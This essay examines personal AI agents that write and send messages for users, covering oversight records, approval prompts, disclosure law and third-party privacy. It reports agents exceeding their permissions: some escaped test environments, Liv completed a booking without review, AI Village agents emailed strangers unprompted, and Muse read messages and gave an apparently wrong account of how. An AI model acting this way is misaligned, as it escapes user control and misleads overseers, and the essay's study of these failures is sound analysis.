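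To see how much of this work is publicly documented, researchers examined 63 sources about agents: 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each source, they recorded whether a reader could clearly identify a given function, could identify it only in part, or could not tell.

| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
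|---|---|---|
| A record of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| A pause before a consequential act | 6 | 40 |
| A check by something independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effect | 2 | 38 |
| A way for someone to contest the act | 1 | 28 |

Many sources mentioned human review or rollback without explaining when the review took place or which effects anyone could reverse. Retrying a failed task did not count as repair, because sending someone the same wrong answer again does not correct it. The only clear description of how to contest an act came from work on contestable AI in general, and it did not describe an agent in use.

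The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Researchers introducing a new way for models to use tools have little reason to describe an appeals procedure in their paper. One person did the main coding, and the sample deliberately favoured sources with a lot of technical detail. Shi and DiFranzo stress that they measured only what is publicly visible, so products may have safeguards that these documents don't mention.

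The argument about records still holds despite these limits, because it doesn't depend on the count. A complete log is little use to a person who has no time to read it, and reading it after a message has been sent can't stop the message. Meta lets Muse's users consult a full record of its actions. For the carer who delegated four replies to get through the evening, that record replaces four decisions with something to read later, which he or she will probably skip.

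"Displaced" may be too hopeful a word, because sometimes nobody takes on the work. At other times it falls to the recipient. If the reply sounds unlike her friend, Ana has to work out whether the friend is angry, in a hurry or using an agent. Shi and DiFranzo found that 30 of their 63 sources clearly described effects on third parties, but they rarely found any arrangement for telling those people what had happened or letting them object. Someone in Ana's position may not know that an agent was involved.

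### What reaches a public register

Companies are also slow to disclose what their agents have done. The security firm Manifold has compiled a register of 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time between an incident's first action and the company's disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of the incidents, and the exact model and version in 12%.

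Vogel writes that the median incident took 70 days "to come to light", but that time may include weeks when a company knew about the incident and had not yet published anything. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of Trulioo, told IT Brew that some delay can be reasonable while a company fixes the weakness. Vogel also reports that a security control detected only 11 of the 59 incidents, which is more direct evidence about whether incidents get noticed. She adds that companies disclosed 42 of them in the four months before the register launched in late October, which could reflect more failures, more openness or both.

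Manifold's cases range from agents escaping their test environments to compromises of software supply chains. They provide little direct evidence about messages to friends, but users of personal assistants are probably less able to notice what their agents did than the operators in such cases, who often have logs and security staff. A user has only a phone and whatever the assistant shows them.

A low count of social incidents is weak evidence that few occur. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, for companies to report agent failures in a common format and preserve detailed records of them. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange deals with cyber incidents, so a tactless refusal to a friend would not qualify. Katie Jacobs Stanton's email entered a public database because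 she talked about it and the press reported what she said, but most users don't have that kind of audience.

### When an agent should ask

If users can't rely on finding mistakes afterwards, the agent has to ask before some acts. Asking before every act would give users back the work the agent was meant to save them. Comparing expected losses gives a rough rule for when to ask. Let p be the chance that the act is wrong, L the loss if a wrong act goes ahead, q the chance that the user catches the error when asked, and c the loss from interrupting the user.

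If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it does ask, the user pays c every time, and some errors still get through because the user misses them, so the expected cost is c + p × L × (1 − q). Asking is the cheaper choice when

p × L × q > c.

The left-hand side is the expected loss that the question prevents. The figures below are invented for illustration, with losses and costs in dollars.

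| Act | p | L | q | p × L × q | c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a meeting time | 0.10 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1 | No |
| Giving a stranger the user's home address | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 16.00 | 1 | Yes |

In this example the agent is five times as likely to be wrong about the meeting as about the address, yet it should ask only about the address, because a second message can move the meeting but can't undo telling a stranger where someone lives. Shi and DiFranzo reach similar advice without a formula. They would concentrate human attention before acts that are consequential or hard to reverse, involve high uncertainty, or affect people other than the user.

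The rule only covers acts that the agent already has authority to perform. If the user only asked which tables were free, the agent isn't allowed to book one, even if the expected loss is less than a dollar. The rule also assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss and that the user doesn't wrongly reject good acts.

In practice, p is the hardest quantity to work with because the agent usually has to estimate it. A model that is confidently mistaken will put p near zero and skip the question when it should ask. In the survey for *Babysitting AI Agents*, 13 of the 17 people who rated overconfidence said they had experienced it. Providers can rely less on the model's estimate by always requiring approval for certain kinds of action, such as sending a message that contains a home address.

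### When approval becomes a habit

The table uses a fixed value for q, the chance that the user catches a wrong disclosure, but q depends on how often the agent has asked before. A user who has approved thirty harmless messages may approve the next one without reading it. Suppose q falls from 0.8 to 0.04. For the home address, p × L × q is then 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.04, or $0.80, which is less than the dollar the interruption costs. An agent that followed the rule literally would then stop asking and send the address.

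That would be the wrong lesson, because the danger is the same even though the safeguard failed. The agent could withhold the address instead, or the provider could cut the trivial questions that wore the user down. Each needless question takes the user's time and makes them less careful with later ones.

Suppose the agent asks about ten meeting times for every address. Those ten questions cost $10 in interruptions and prevent at most $4 of expected loss. If they also reduce q for the address from 0.8 to 0.3, they add $10 of expected loss (0.02 × 1,000 × 0.5). An agent that judged each question separately would not count this added loss.

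How fast q falls in real use is unknown. Shi and DiFranzo say that constant approval can lead to habituation, fatigue and superficial consent. This is plausible, but they did not measure it and leave it for future experiments. They cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that people may accept an AI system's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. That finding was about advice, and an agent's approval prompts may work differently.

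There is some evidence that users mind interruptions less than designers fear. Participants in the survey for *Babysitting AI Agents* gave needless requests for permission an average severity of 1.93 out of 5, among the lowest of any failure. This suggests that c is small for a single question, at least for experienced users. But we can't infer from this rating how the fortieth question of the day affects their attention, and users who have stopped reading the prompts may find them no trouble.

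The wording of the prompt also affects q. "Shall I reply to Ana?" gives the user almost no way to spot an error. A prompt that shows the recipient, the exact text and any personal detail the agent has added makes errors visible, but it takes longer to read and so raises c. Shi and DiFranzo recommend showing the exact effect and the remaining alternatives. For consequential or vaguely specified tasks, *Babysitting AI Agents* suggests a dry run, in which the user previews the whole sequence of actions before the agent starts. If the agent is handling a sale, the preview might show that it planned to give out an address before the user had chosen a buyer.

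### Losses that fall on other people

So far, the rule includes only costs to the user. Suppose a mutual friend writes to ask about the weekend, and the agent is about to reply that Ana is giving a dinner on Saturday, with her address. If sharing this turns out to be a mistake, the user faces an awkward conversation, worth perhaps $20. With p at 0.02 and q at 0.8, asking the user first would prevent $0.32 of expected loss, so the agent sends the message. If the disclosure would also cost Ana $980, including her loss raises L to $1,000, and asking would prevent $16 of expected loss. The agent should then ask before sending the same message.

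A provider that learns what matters from its users' complaints will tend to leave out Ana's $980, because she isn't a customer and may not know that an agent was involved. The user also has a reason to leave it out, because only the user has to deal with the interruption, while most of the benefit goes to Ana.

Some of the user's own losses are also hard to measure in money. The agent was right not to ask Stanton about her innocuous email if L includes only the damage done by a message's contents. But if L also includes the user's loss of the choice whether to write at all, an agent should ask before writing to people more often than the number of damaged friendships would suggest.

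Even if the agent gives Ana's loss proper weight, it will still ask the user, who may not know the answer. The user might read the whole reply to the mutual friend and approve it without knowing that Ana has been avoiding that friend for months.

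## Social norms, and who seems to be speaking

The reply about Ana's dinner was accurate and the user had approved it, but it was still the wrong thing to tell that friend. Social norms are shared expectations about who should say what to whom, and Ana may resent a breach of them even if the agent did exactly what its user wanted. An agent can breach them by sending the wrong message, by sending one that only its user could properly send, or by leaving the recipient mistaken about who is speaking, and a single email can do all three.

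### Three breaches

Suppose Ana's father dies. The agent finds the news in the user's inbox and, under a standing permission, writes to her.

The message may be wrong in its tone, timing or audience. It might begin "Hope you're having a great week!" or go to everyone on the dinner thread. People make these mistakes too, and a more capable model should make fewer of them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, criticises an experiment in which an agent made mistakes with orders and then often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". The suppliers needed to know about the changes, but one calm email would have been enough.

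A message can also have the right wording and timing but come from the wrong source. A condolence from the agent leads Ana to believe that a friend has taken in what happened to her, but the user may not yet know that her father is dead. Thanks and apologies can mislead people in a similar way. When Muse apologised to the keyboard buyer in Matt Robb's name, Robb didn't yet know there was anything to apologise for.

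Consent also has to come from the user. If Ana asks whether she may give the user's phone number to her cousin, the agent's "of course" isn't consent unless the user has agreed. A user can authorise somebody else to agree to things, as people do with a power of attorney, but can't authorise another person or an agent to be sorry for them.

The remaining breach is misleading the recipient about who is speaking. Ana may believe that the user chose the words and that the user decided to write. Only the first belief is false if the user typed "send Ana my condolences", but both are false if the agent wrote unprompted. This is different from a false statement in the text, though one message can do both. "Yep, I'm here!" misled the keyboard buyer about where the seller was and about who "I" was.

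### The secretary's condolence letter

Secretaries wrote condolence letters long before agents existed. The user's secretary could have sent Ana the same letter, word for word, and signed it with the user's name. Any complaint that applies equally to the secretary is not specific to AI.

The wrong message fails this test at once. A letter that misspells the father's name hurts Ana just as much whoever typed it.

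Whether a condolence letter expresses any of the user's sympathy depends a lot on what the user did. A user who hears the news and asks the secretary or an agent to write has at least thought of Ana for a moment. If the secretary reads about the death in a newspaper and writes without telling the user, the letter expresses none of the user's sympathy, just as an agent's wouldn't. But the secretary has read about the death and perhaps felt sorry, and could have signed the letter in his or her own name and meant it. An agent, on the usual view, has no sympathy of its own to offer. A good secretary would probably have told the user, "You'll want to write this one yourself." Providers could train agents to do the same.

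Whether the letter misleads Ana depends on what she expects. A customer who gets a letter from the head of a large company assumes that the staff wrote it. Ana doesn't assume this about a letter from a friend, and she would feel fooled if she learned about the secretary. Few people have ever had secretaries, though, and their friends usually knew about them. Anyone with a phone can use an agent for the same service, so Ana can't tell whether her friend had help, and she can't rule out that no one thought about her when the letter was written.

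### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, received an email on Christmas Day 2025 thanking him for four decades of work. It came from AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage lets several agents pursue goals online while the public watches. The email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", the name of one of Anthropic's models.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the events from public data on the project's website, so the case rests on much more than the recipient's word. The agent added ".patch" to the web address of one of Pike's code contributions, which revealed his email address. It then filled in the recipient, subject and text over several short sessions, clicked "send", and confirmed that the sent count had risen from 58 to 59. It had already thanked the designers of two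 other programming languages that morning.

"I can't remember the last time I was this angry," Pike wrote in a public response. He objected to the money and resources that go into AI, and to its machines thanking him for pursuing simpler software.

The email did not deceive Pike, since it was signed by a Claude model and carried a notice that he was interacting with an AI system. Its tone was polite, if fulsome, but nobody felt the gratitude it expressed. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, reproduces the instruction, which told the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week and to get confirmation that each recipient appreciated it. No person at the project had decided to thank Pike. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, received a similar email signed by a different Claude model. In *Thanks AI!*,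 he described it as an attempt "to express an emotion unfelt".

According to AI Digest, the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness by Christmas Day and had received one confirmed warm reply, from a woman with a chair-caning business. Two well-known programmers complained, one with the single word "Stop." The exact count is uncertain because a model wrote this narrative, and the page carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. Most recipients seem to have said nothing. They may have been pleased or annoyed, or may never have seen the email.

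Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied to Willison that the agents had not been emailing many people until recently. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but reactions had been worse than the team expected, and it told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. He is probably right about the time, since Pike could have deleted the message in seconds, but lost time wasn't what angered Pike. Willison objected that agents should not contact strangers without a person reviewing the message. A reviewer could have asked whether anyone actually wanted to thank Pike.

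Willison also faults the signature. Some people who saw the email were outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. Even a signature that correctly names the model can mislead people about who deployed it.

Disclosure can be just as incomplete within a family. The technology consultant Shelly Palmer had an agent that introduced itself in a family group text. Relatives can learn from such an introduction that software is writing, but not whether Palmer will read their replies. The introduction also can't settle whether an agent belongs in a family conversation.

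### Liv in the group chat

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an agent that Leonardo Borges built on OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude and added to his friends' group chats in February 2026. Over two months, Liv took part in seven WhatsApp groups and two Signal groups with roughly 15 to 20 people. Borges analysed about 16,000 messages, some from before Liv joined, and twelve group members answered written questions about how they saw Liv.

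Borges built the agent, used it, studied it and coded the data alone, and he now sells a version of it. The paper discloses all this and asks readers to discount its claims accordingly. People who left the groups or refused to have Liv there are missing from the results. The chat logs are good evidence that the events below happened, but they can't show how common such events are.

Borges and Gill argue that people start treating an agent as someone rather than a tool because of where its maker places it in their lives. They list six design choices that contribute: a name, a picture, an entry in the user's contacts, a personality modelled on a particular person, membership of group chats, and memory. Borges had used the same underlying model for years without any such reaction. Since he added all six within weeks, the study can't show which mattered.

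One friend posted a picture of her baby and later wrote, "Liv, why didn't you react to the photo of my son?" She knew Liv was an AI agent and had agreed to its presence, though not necessarily to its reading the photo. In a group where friends react to baby pictures, silence looks like indifference, so an agent that takes part under its own name can breach a norm by not reacting.

Her complaint is hard to reconcile with a strict view of which messages need a person behind them. She wanted a heart from Liv, even though it would have expressed no more feeling than the email to Pike did. She had got to know Liv as a member of the group, whereas Pike had never heard from his correspondent and had not invited it to write. Whether a message needs a person behind it seems to depend partly on the relationship the recipient thinks she is in. It also matters whose message it is, since a heart from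 Liv would have been Liv's own and could not have replaced one from Borges.

Everyone in the groups knew that Liv was software, but Borges and Gill say that members still couldn't tell whether Borges had asked for a particular message, had left a standing instruction that produced it, or had played no part in it. He once told Liv to sort out a venue with the group, and it completed the booking without his review. His friends couldn't know whether he liked the place or had even heard of it. This uncertainty also gives the user an excuse ("Oh, that was Liv, not me") that friends can't check. Borges and Gill infer the uncertainty from the chats; Borges did not test whether members could identify where messages came from. But the inference is sound, because all three kinds of message came from the same contact and looked the same.

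The groups had no settled norms for dealing with Liv, the agent. In one group, Borges asked each member by name whether they were comfortable with Liv. In another, somebody asked who Liv was. Friends created a third group to try to break the agent. When Borges explained the technology, one member objected that he was "ruining the magic".

### How people judge senders who use AI

Most experiments on these judgments concern AI that helps a person write. Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) studied "smart replies", the short answers that a messaging program suggests. Zhu and Molnar (2025) report in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* that people in that study rated their partners more negatively when they thought the partner had used smart replies. Actual use, however, improved how people saw each other, according to a literature review in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024).

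The penalty may arise because recipients take the use of AI as a sign that the sender is cold, or because they stop treating the message as evidence of warmth. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested unkind messages as well as kind ones to separate these explanations. If AI use itself made senders seem cold, it should make a boast look worse too.

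In the first study, 119 people imagined a message from a friend called John and rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person, and a cold person, would be to write like that. Calling the two ratings w and c, the researchers computed

w / (w + c).

A score of 0.5 means that the message gives no information about which sort of person John is. An unlabelled apology scored 0.75 on average and an unlabelled message of blame scored 0.39. With a label saying that AI had helped write parts of the message, both scored 0.50. The fall for the apology is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise for blame could be.

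Another 280 people then rated how warm John seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem clearly less warm when he thanked or apologised. It made him seem slightly warmer when he boasted or blamed others. These small rises could be chance, but there was no sign of the drop in warmth that a general dislike of AI would cause. Participants mostly supposed that John had used AI because he needed help finding the words. They blamed his character in only 9 of their 145 explanations.

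ChatGPT had written all the messages, labelled or not, so the difference came entirely from what participants believed. The label also implied that John had decided to apologise and had helped write the message. When an agent acts under a standing permission, its user may have done neither. If the explanation that Khadpe and colleagues support is right, learning that such an agent was involved should make an apology count for even less, but they didn't test this.

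Zhu and Molnar studied how people judge the sender of a message when nobody mentions AI. In November 2024 they showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex", which was either thanks from a close friend, one of two job applications or feedback from a colleague. Participants rated Alex on ten traits such as sincerity and intelligence. The researchers standardised the ratings, so zero is about average for the study.

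| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI might have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as they would someone who had written every word. A reminder that Alex might have used AI lowered opinions a little. If the reminded group's impression was a weighted average of how people judge someone they know used AI and someone they know didn't, the weight on AI was (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or about 19%.

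The researchers call these impressions overly positive and point out that 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous fortnight. But that figure counts people, and the share of messages written entirely by AI could be well below 19%. The result for people who were told nothing is more telling, because they made no allowance for AI at all, which is too little if any emails are written entirely by AI. Recipients may have become warier after two more years of AI-written email.

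People can be kinder about AI use in real relationships than in these scenarios. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants saw another person's use of AI advice as a sign of effort, and one said she almost cried on learning that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. A few found it insincere. All the participants used AI for such advice themselves, so they may be unusually tolerant. The mother had also worried about the relationship, looked for help and then talked to her daughter herself. An agent that answered the daughter's messages unasked would have removed the effort that moved the daughter. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they were close to.

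There is also field evidence from *When Influencers Delegate Replies*, which studied a social media platform that introduced agents to answer comments by themselves on influencers' behalf. The feature reached accounts at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in commenting between users who had received an AI reply and users who hadn't. Those who received one commented more on the influencer's later posts. The effect was stronger among loyal followers, when the influencer had rarely replied before, and when the reply was prompt, relevant and in the influencer's style. It was weaker for more commercial influencers.

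Followers therefore don't always punish delegation, but a comment count doesn't measure how they would judge the influencer if they thought about who had replied. The gains were largest where the reply best matched the influencer's own voice, which could equally mean that followers enjoyed a good answer or that they believed the influencer had written it. Followers who had never had a reply also lose little if an agent sends one, whereas Ana is used to hearing from her friend and could lose more.

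### The argument for disclosure

Disclosure means telling the recipient that an AI agent wrote or sent the message. The case for it can be set out in steps.

1. People treat a personal message as evidence about its sender, for example that he or she knew of a death and cared enough to write.
2. If an agent wrote and sent the message by itself, most of that evidence is missing.
3. A recipient who hears nothing about an agent will assume that the user wrote the message.
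4. She will therefore rely on a false belief about something that matters to her.
5. It is wrong to leave someone with such a belief knowingly when it is easy to correct.
6. Disclosure corrects it easily.

It follows that the user should tell the recipient or make sure that the agent does. The experiments support the first three steps fairly well, at least for people imagining a message from a friend or stranger. The fourth follows from them. The fifth is a moral claim that most people accept in other settings, such as selling a car with a hidden fault. That claim applies only to users who know what their agent sent. Many don't, so a provider that wants recipients to rely on disclosure will have to build it into the agent.

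Hardly anyone feels cheated by a politician's ghostwritten speech or the verse in a sympathy card, because everybody knows about speechwriters and can see that the verse is printed. These cases aren't counterexamples, because the third step fails and there is no false belief to correct. The same could become true of agents if people came to expect them. For now, participants in Zhu and Molnar's study guessed that 34% of the people close to them had ever used AI to write or edit a message, compared with 42% of Americans in general.

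A harder objection is that AI help comes in degrees. Few people think a spelling correction needs to be disclosed, and there is no obvious point between a spelling correction and a letter written entirely by an agent where disclosure becomes necessary. The amount of help does seem to matter to recipients. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher (2023) in which people found an AI-assisted apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive, but reacted less strongly if the AI had only translated the text or corrected its grammar.

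Whether the user decided to send a message to this person and would stand by its contents is a better guide to whether it is the user's own than how many of its words came from the AI. Someone who dictates three clumsy sentences and has an agent smooth them out easily meets this test. Someone who reads a draft properly and approves it probably meets it for a lunch date, but less clearly for a condolence, where the recipient will take the phrasing as a sign of care. A message sent under a standing permission fails, however short it is, because the user didn't decide to send that particular message. Some cases remain borderline, as they do in ordinary honesty when a guest praises a bad meal.

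The best-supported objection to voluntary disclosure is that it puts honest users at a disadvantage. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, participants rated Alex 1.37 points lower when they learned that AI had written everything than when they learned nothing about its use. Senders who keep quiet avoid this penalty unless someone finds out, so Zhu and Molnar expect people to hide their use of AI. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* cites a finding by Draxler and colleagues that writers feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

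The penalty discourages disclosure, which weakens the sixth step. It also strengthens the fourth, because recipients would be unlikely to change their opinion so much over something that didn't matter to them. Part of the penalty may be an accurate response to losing evidence. But part will fall on people who deserve no blame, such as a carer who owes four replies in an evening or someone writing in a second language, because the label "Written with AI" doesn't distinguish them from people who couldn't be bothered.

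More specific wording would help. A recipient who reads "My assistant is answering for me while I'm at the hospital; I'll read your reply tonight" knows who wrote the message, why, and whether a person will see the answer. This wording would also have cleared up most of the confusion over Liv. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should identify their purpose and the person who authorised them. Its proposal is aimed at websites and platforms, which could receive this information in a form that people never see, but Ana would need it in words.

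Finally, Pike's email shows that a message can still offend when disclosure works as intended. The argument concerns only false beliefs, so this doesn't refute it, but it does mean a provider can't make an agent's condolences acceptable by adding a disclosure at the bottom. Disclosure may even make such a message worse for the recipient, who would otherwise have taken comfort from it. It is better for the agent to tell the user about the death and let the user write the letter.

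### What disclosure laws require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system, at the latest at the first interaction. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. The wording doesn't restrict "people" to the provider's customers, so it seems to protect Ana when an agent writes to her and handles her answers by itself. An email from her friend's usual address doesn't make it obvious that she is dealing with an AI system. If the agent only drafts a letter that the user reads and sends, it is much harder to say that the system is interacting with her directly.

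The user has no matching duty. The Act calls someone who uses an AI system its deployer, but the definition excludes people using it for personal, non-professional activities. Professional users must disclose AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A separate rule requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-detectable form, except for help with standard editing. That exception covers uses like spelling correction. When text is marked, the mark won't help Ana unless her mail program displays it, because only software can read it.

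The law is less clear for people who build their own agents. Borges and Gill say that an adult who builds and deploys a personal agent falls outside existing regulatory frameworks, but they don't analyse Article 50. The Act's exemption for personal use covers deployers, while its definition of a provider includes anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use. On a literal reading, a hobbyist in the EU who writes an agent and lets it interact with friends could be a provider with a duty to disclose. Regulators seem unlikely to pursue such a person, and someone who only installs OpenClaw and changes a few settings has a good argument that somebody else is the provider.

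California's bot law, in force since July 2019, can apply to private individuals but covers much less. As passed, it forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user's purpose must also be to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person.

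Even Robb's keyboard sale would probably have fallen outside this law if the buyer had been in California. The sale was a commercial transaction, but Robb did not intend to mislead anyone, and a personal Facebook account that an agent sometimes uses is not an account run almost entirely by software. The email to Pike was not selling anything, and it disclosed that it came from an AI. A condolence letter to Ana would not be selling anything either, so the user could let an agent write and sign it without breaking the law.

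## The privacy of people who never agreed

Even if Ana knows that an agent will handle her answer, she has no say over what happens to it next. The agent may keep the answer and use it months later in a message to somebody else. It can also read everything else she has sent the user, most of which she sent before the user had an agent.

Inboxes and group chats consist largely of what other people wrote. Users can agree to an agent reading their own drafts and calendar, but the same permission also gives it access to other people's messages. Georgia Tech researcher Veronica Rivera told the Associated Press that the agent also reads "what your friends and family sent you, even if they never explicitly agreed", the Los Angeles Times reports. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add to what Muse remembers about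 their friends, family and contacts. That number is an upper limit, since people had downloaded Muse a little over 10 million times by November, according to *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But each of those users may have hundreds of correspondents.

Requiring the agent to get consent from all of them would be too strict. Ana has always known that the user might show her email to a partner, and a spam filter has scanned every message she sent. If every sender had to agree before software could process a message, nobody could search their own mailbox. But the user's consent alone is not enough, so a workable standard has to separate the uses of Ana's email that she could reasonably expect from those she couldn't.

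### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed such a standard in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In her view, privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. She does not equate privacy with secrecy or with control over everything about oneself. She describes a flow by its sender, recipient, subject (the person it is about), type of information, and transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, a legal duty to report, or payment).

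Suppose the user misses Ana's dinner because another friend, Ben, needed a lift home from chemotherapy. Ben had told the user about his cancer by email and asked the user not to tell anyone else. When Ana writes to ask what happened, the agent searches the mailbox for the reason and answers, "So sorry, I was driving Ben home from chemo."

| Parameter | Ben's email to the user | The agent's reply to Ana |
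|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ben | The user, through the agent |
| Recipient | The user | Ana |
| Subject | Ben | Ben |
| Type of information | His illness | His illness |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | As an excuse, without Ben's agreement |

The reply wrongs Ben even though it is true, polite and useful to the user, because it passes the information to a new recipient on terms he did not accept. The user might have approved the reply in a hurry, but can't waive Ben's objection for him.

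A small change in the circumstances or the wording can make the reply acceptable. If Ana is Ben's sister and organises his lifts, he probably expects her to hear about this one. If the agent writes only that a friend needed help, Ana gets her explanation without learning anything about Ben's health. But people often leave the transmission principle unstated. Ben might have written only "bad news from the hospital" and trusted his friend to understand, and the agent would have had to infer from the subject and the friendship that the news was confidential.

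A common objection to the theory is that it favours existing customs, even bad ones, and offers little guidance where no custom exists yet. Nissenbaum allows a new flow of information to depart from custom if it serves the purposes of the setting better, as when a friend tells a paramedic about Ben's treatment after he collapses. This answers the objection about bad customs better than the one about missing customs. Most people would agree that the agent shouldn't have told Ana, but there is much less agreement about whether a company Ben has never dealt with may store his email.

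### Agreeing to an agent's presence

Borges and Gill distinguish consent to an agent's presence in group chats from consent to its processing of what people write there. One friend, who had agreed to Liv joining when Leonardo Borges asked, posted a photo of her baby, who could not consent. Nobody had explained that Liv would convert every message and image into data it could store, in a memory that belonged to Borges and that the others could not see or check.

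Borges and Gill think that people misjudge this because they are used to private chatbots, whose memories are about the person talking to them. They credit OpenAI with recognising the difference when it brought ChatGPT into group chats in 2025. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use personal memory in those chats or create new memories from them.

An agent can't answer a message it hasn't read, so someone who welcomes it into a chat has presumably accepted some processing of her messages, but not necessarily their storage for months or their use in a conversation with other people. If a user asks, "Is it all right if Liv joins?", the others are agreeing only to the agent's presence. They could object to storage and search if the user said, "Liv will store what we write, and I'll be able to search it." Refusing gets harder when several members bring agents. Borges and Gill imagine a group of five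 in which three members each bring one, and a friend who objected to all three might have to leave.

When an agent handles an inbox, the user doesn't usually ask even the simpler question. The people who wrote the messages find out about the agent only if somebody tells them.

The agent may read something it shouldn't, keep it too long, or pass it on to the wrong person, and a safeguard against one of these harms may not prevent the others.

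### Reading: Jason Aten's messages

In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, was exchanging messages about the new iPhones with his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, Muse then sent Aten a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also pointed out a message from his editor about Monday's column. Aten said he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered refusing it.

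When Aten asked Muse how it knew, it said it had seen the notifications on his Mac. He didn't believe this, because he found that message syncing was active and had reached row 187,462 of his Messages database. He didn't know how many messages that represented.

Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without consent. Andy Stone, its vice-president of communications, said the feature was opt-in and required both a Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app open almost every file on the computer. David Singleton, another Meta executive, said that even a bug in Muse could not bypass these protections, and that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off.

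An independent check supports part of Meta's case. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) added test code to his Mac app to see whether it could open the Messages database, and the system blocked it. He then tried to reach the database through another program that might already have access, and the Mac displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Reece was testing his own app on his own computer, so he could not establish what had happened on Aten's. Aten may have granted access and forgotten, a mistake similar to Matt Robb's when he misjudged what "Allow Always" covered. Alternatively, something may have failed that Reece's test didn't reproduce.

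The dispute is about whether Aten consented; nobody claims that Robles or the editor did. Even if Meta is entirely right, Aten's choice in his settings let an agent use two other people's messages to make suggestions. The editor might not mind, since reminding a columnist of a deadline is close to what the message was for. But the same setting would also have given the agent access to a message from a source who had asked for secrecy.

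Notifications do seem to have been the route in a separate case on Android phones. The Straits Times describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default, and Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI. Meta called the examples it was shown "isolated incidents" and said that Muse reaches other apps only with explicit permission. Because Reuters reproduced the access, the evidence is stronger here than in Aten's case. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the sister's messages in transit, but it can't protect them once they appear on the recipient's screen.

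OpenAI offers similar access openly. Since August, ChatGPT on the Mac has been able to search a user's text messages and draft and send replies, if the user installs a plugin and grants several permissions. OpenAI says it builds no index of the messages and doesn't start reading them just because the plugin is on. These are real limits, but a critic told Fortune (2026) that if he turned the feature on, the people he writes to "will never be notified".

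On 2 October Apple announced that it would require "very explicit user action" before an app could get Full Disk Access. It said some developers were using the setting in ways that users did not fully understand. Apple also mentioned a risk to the privacy of the people its users correspond with (Lung, 2026, *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps*). It named no product. The announcement came days after Aten's story, but Apple did not give the story as its reason (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*).

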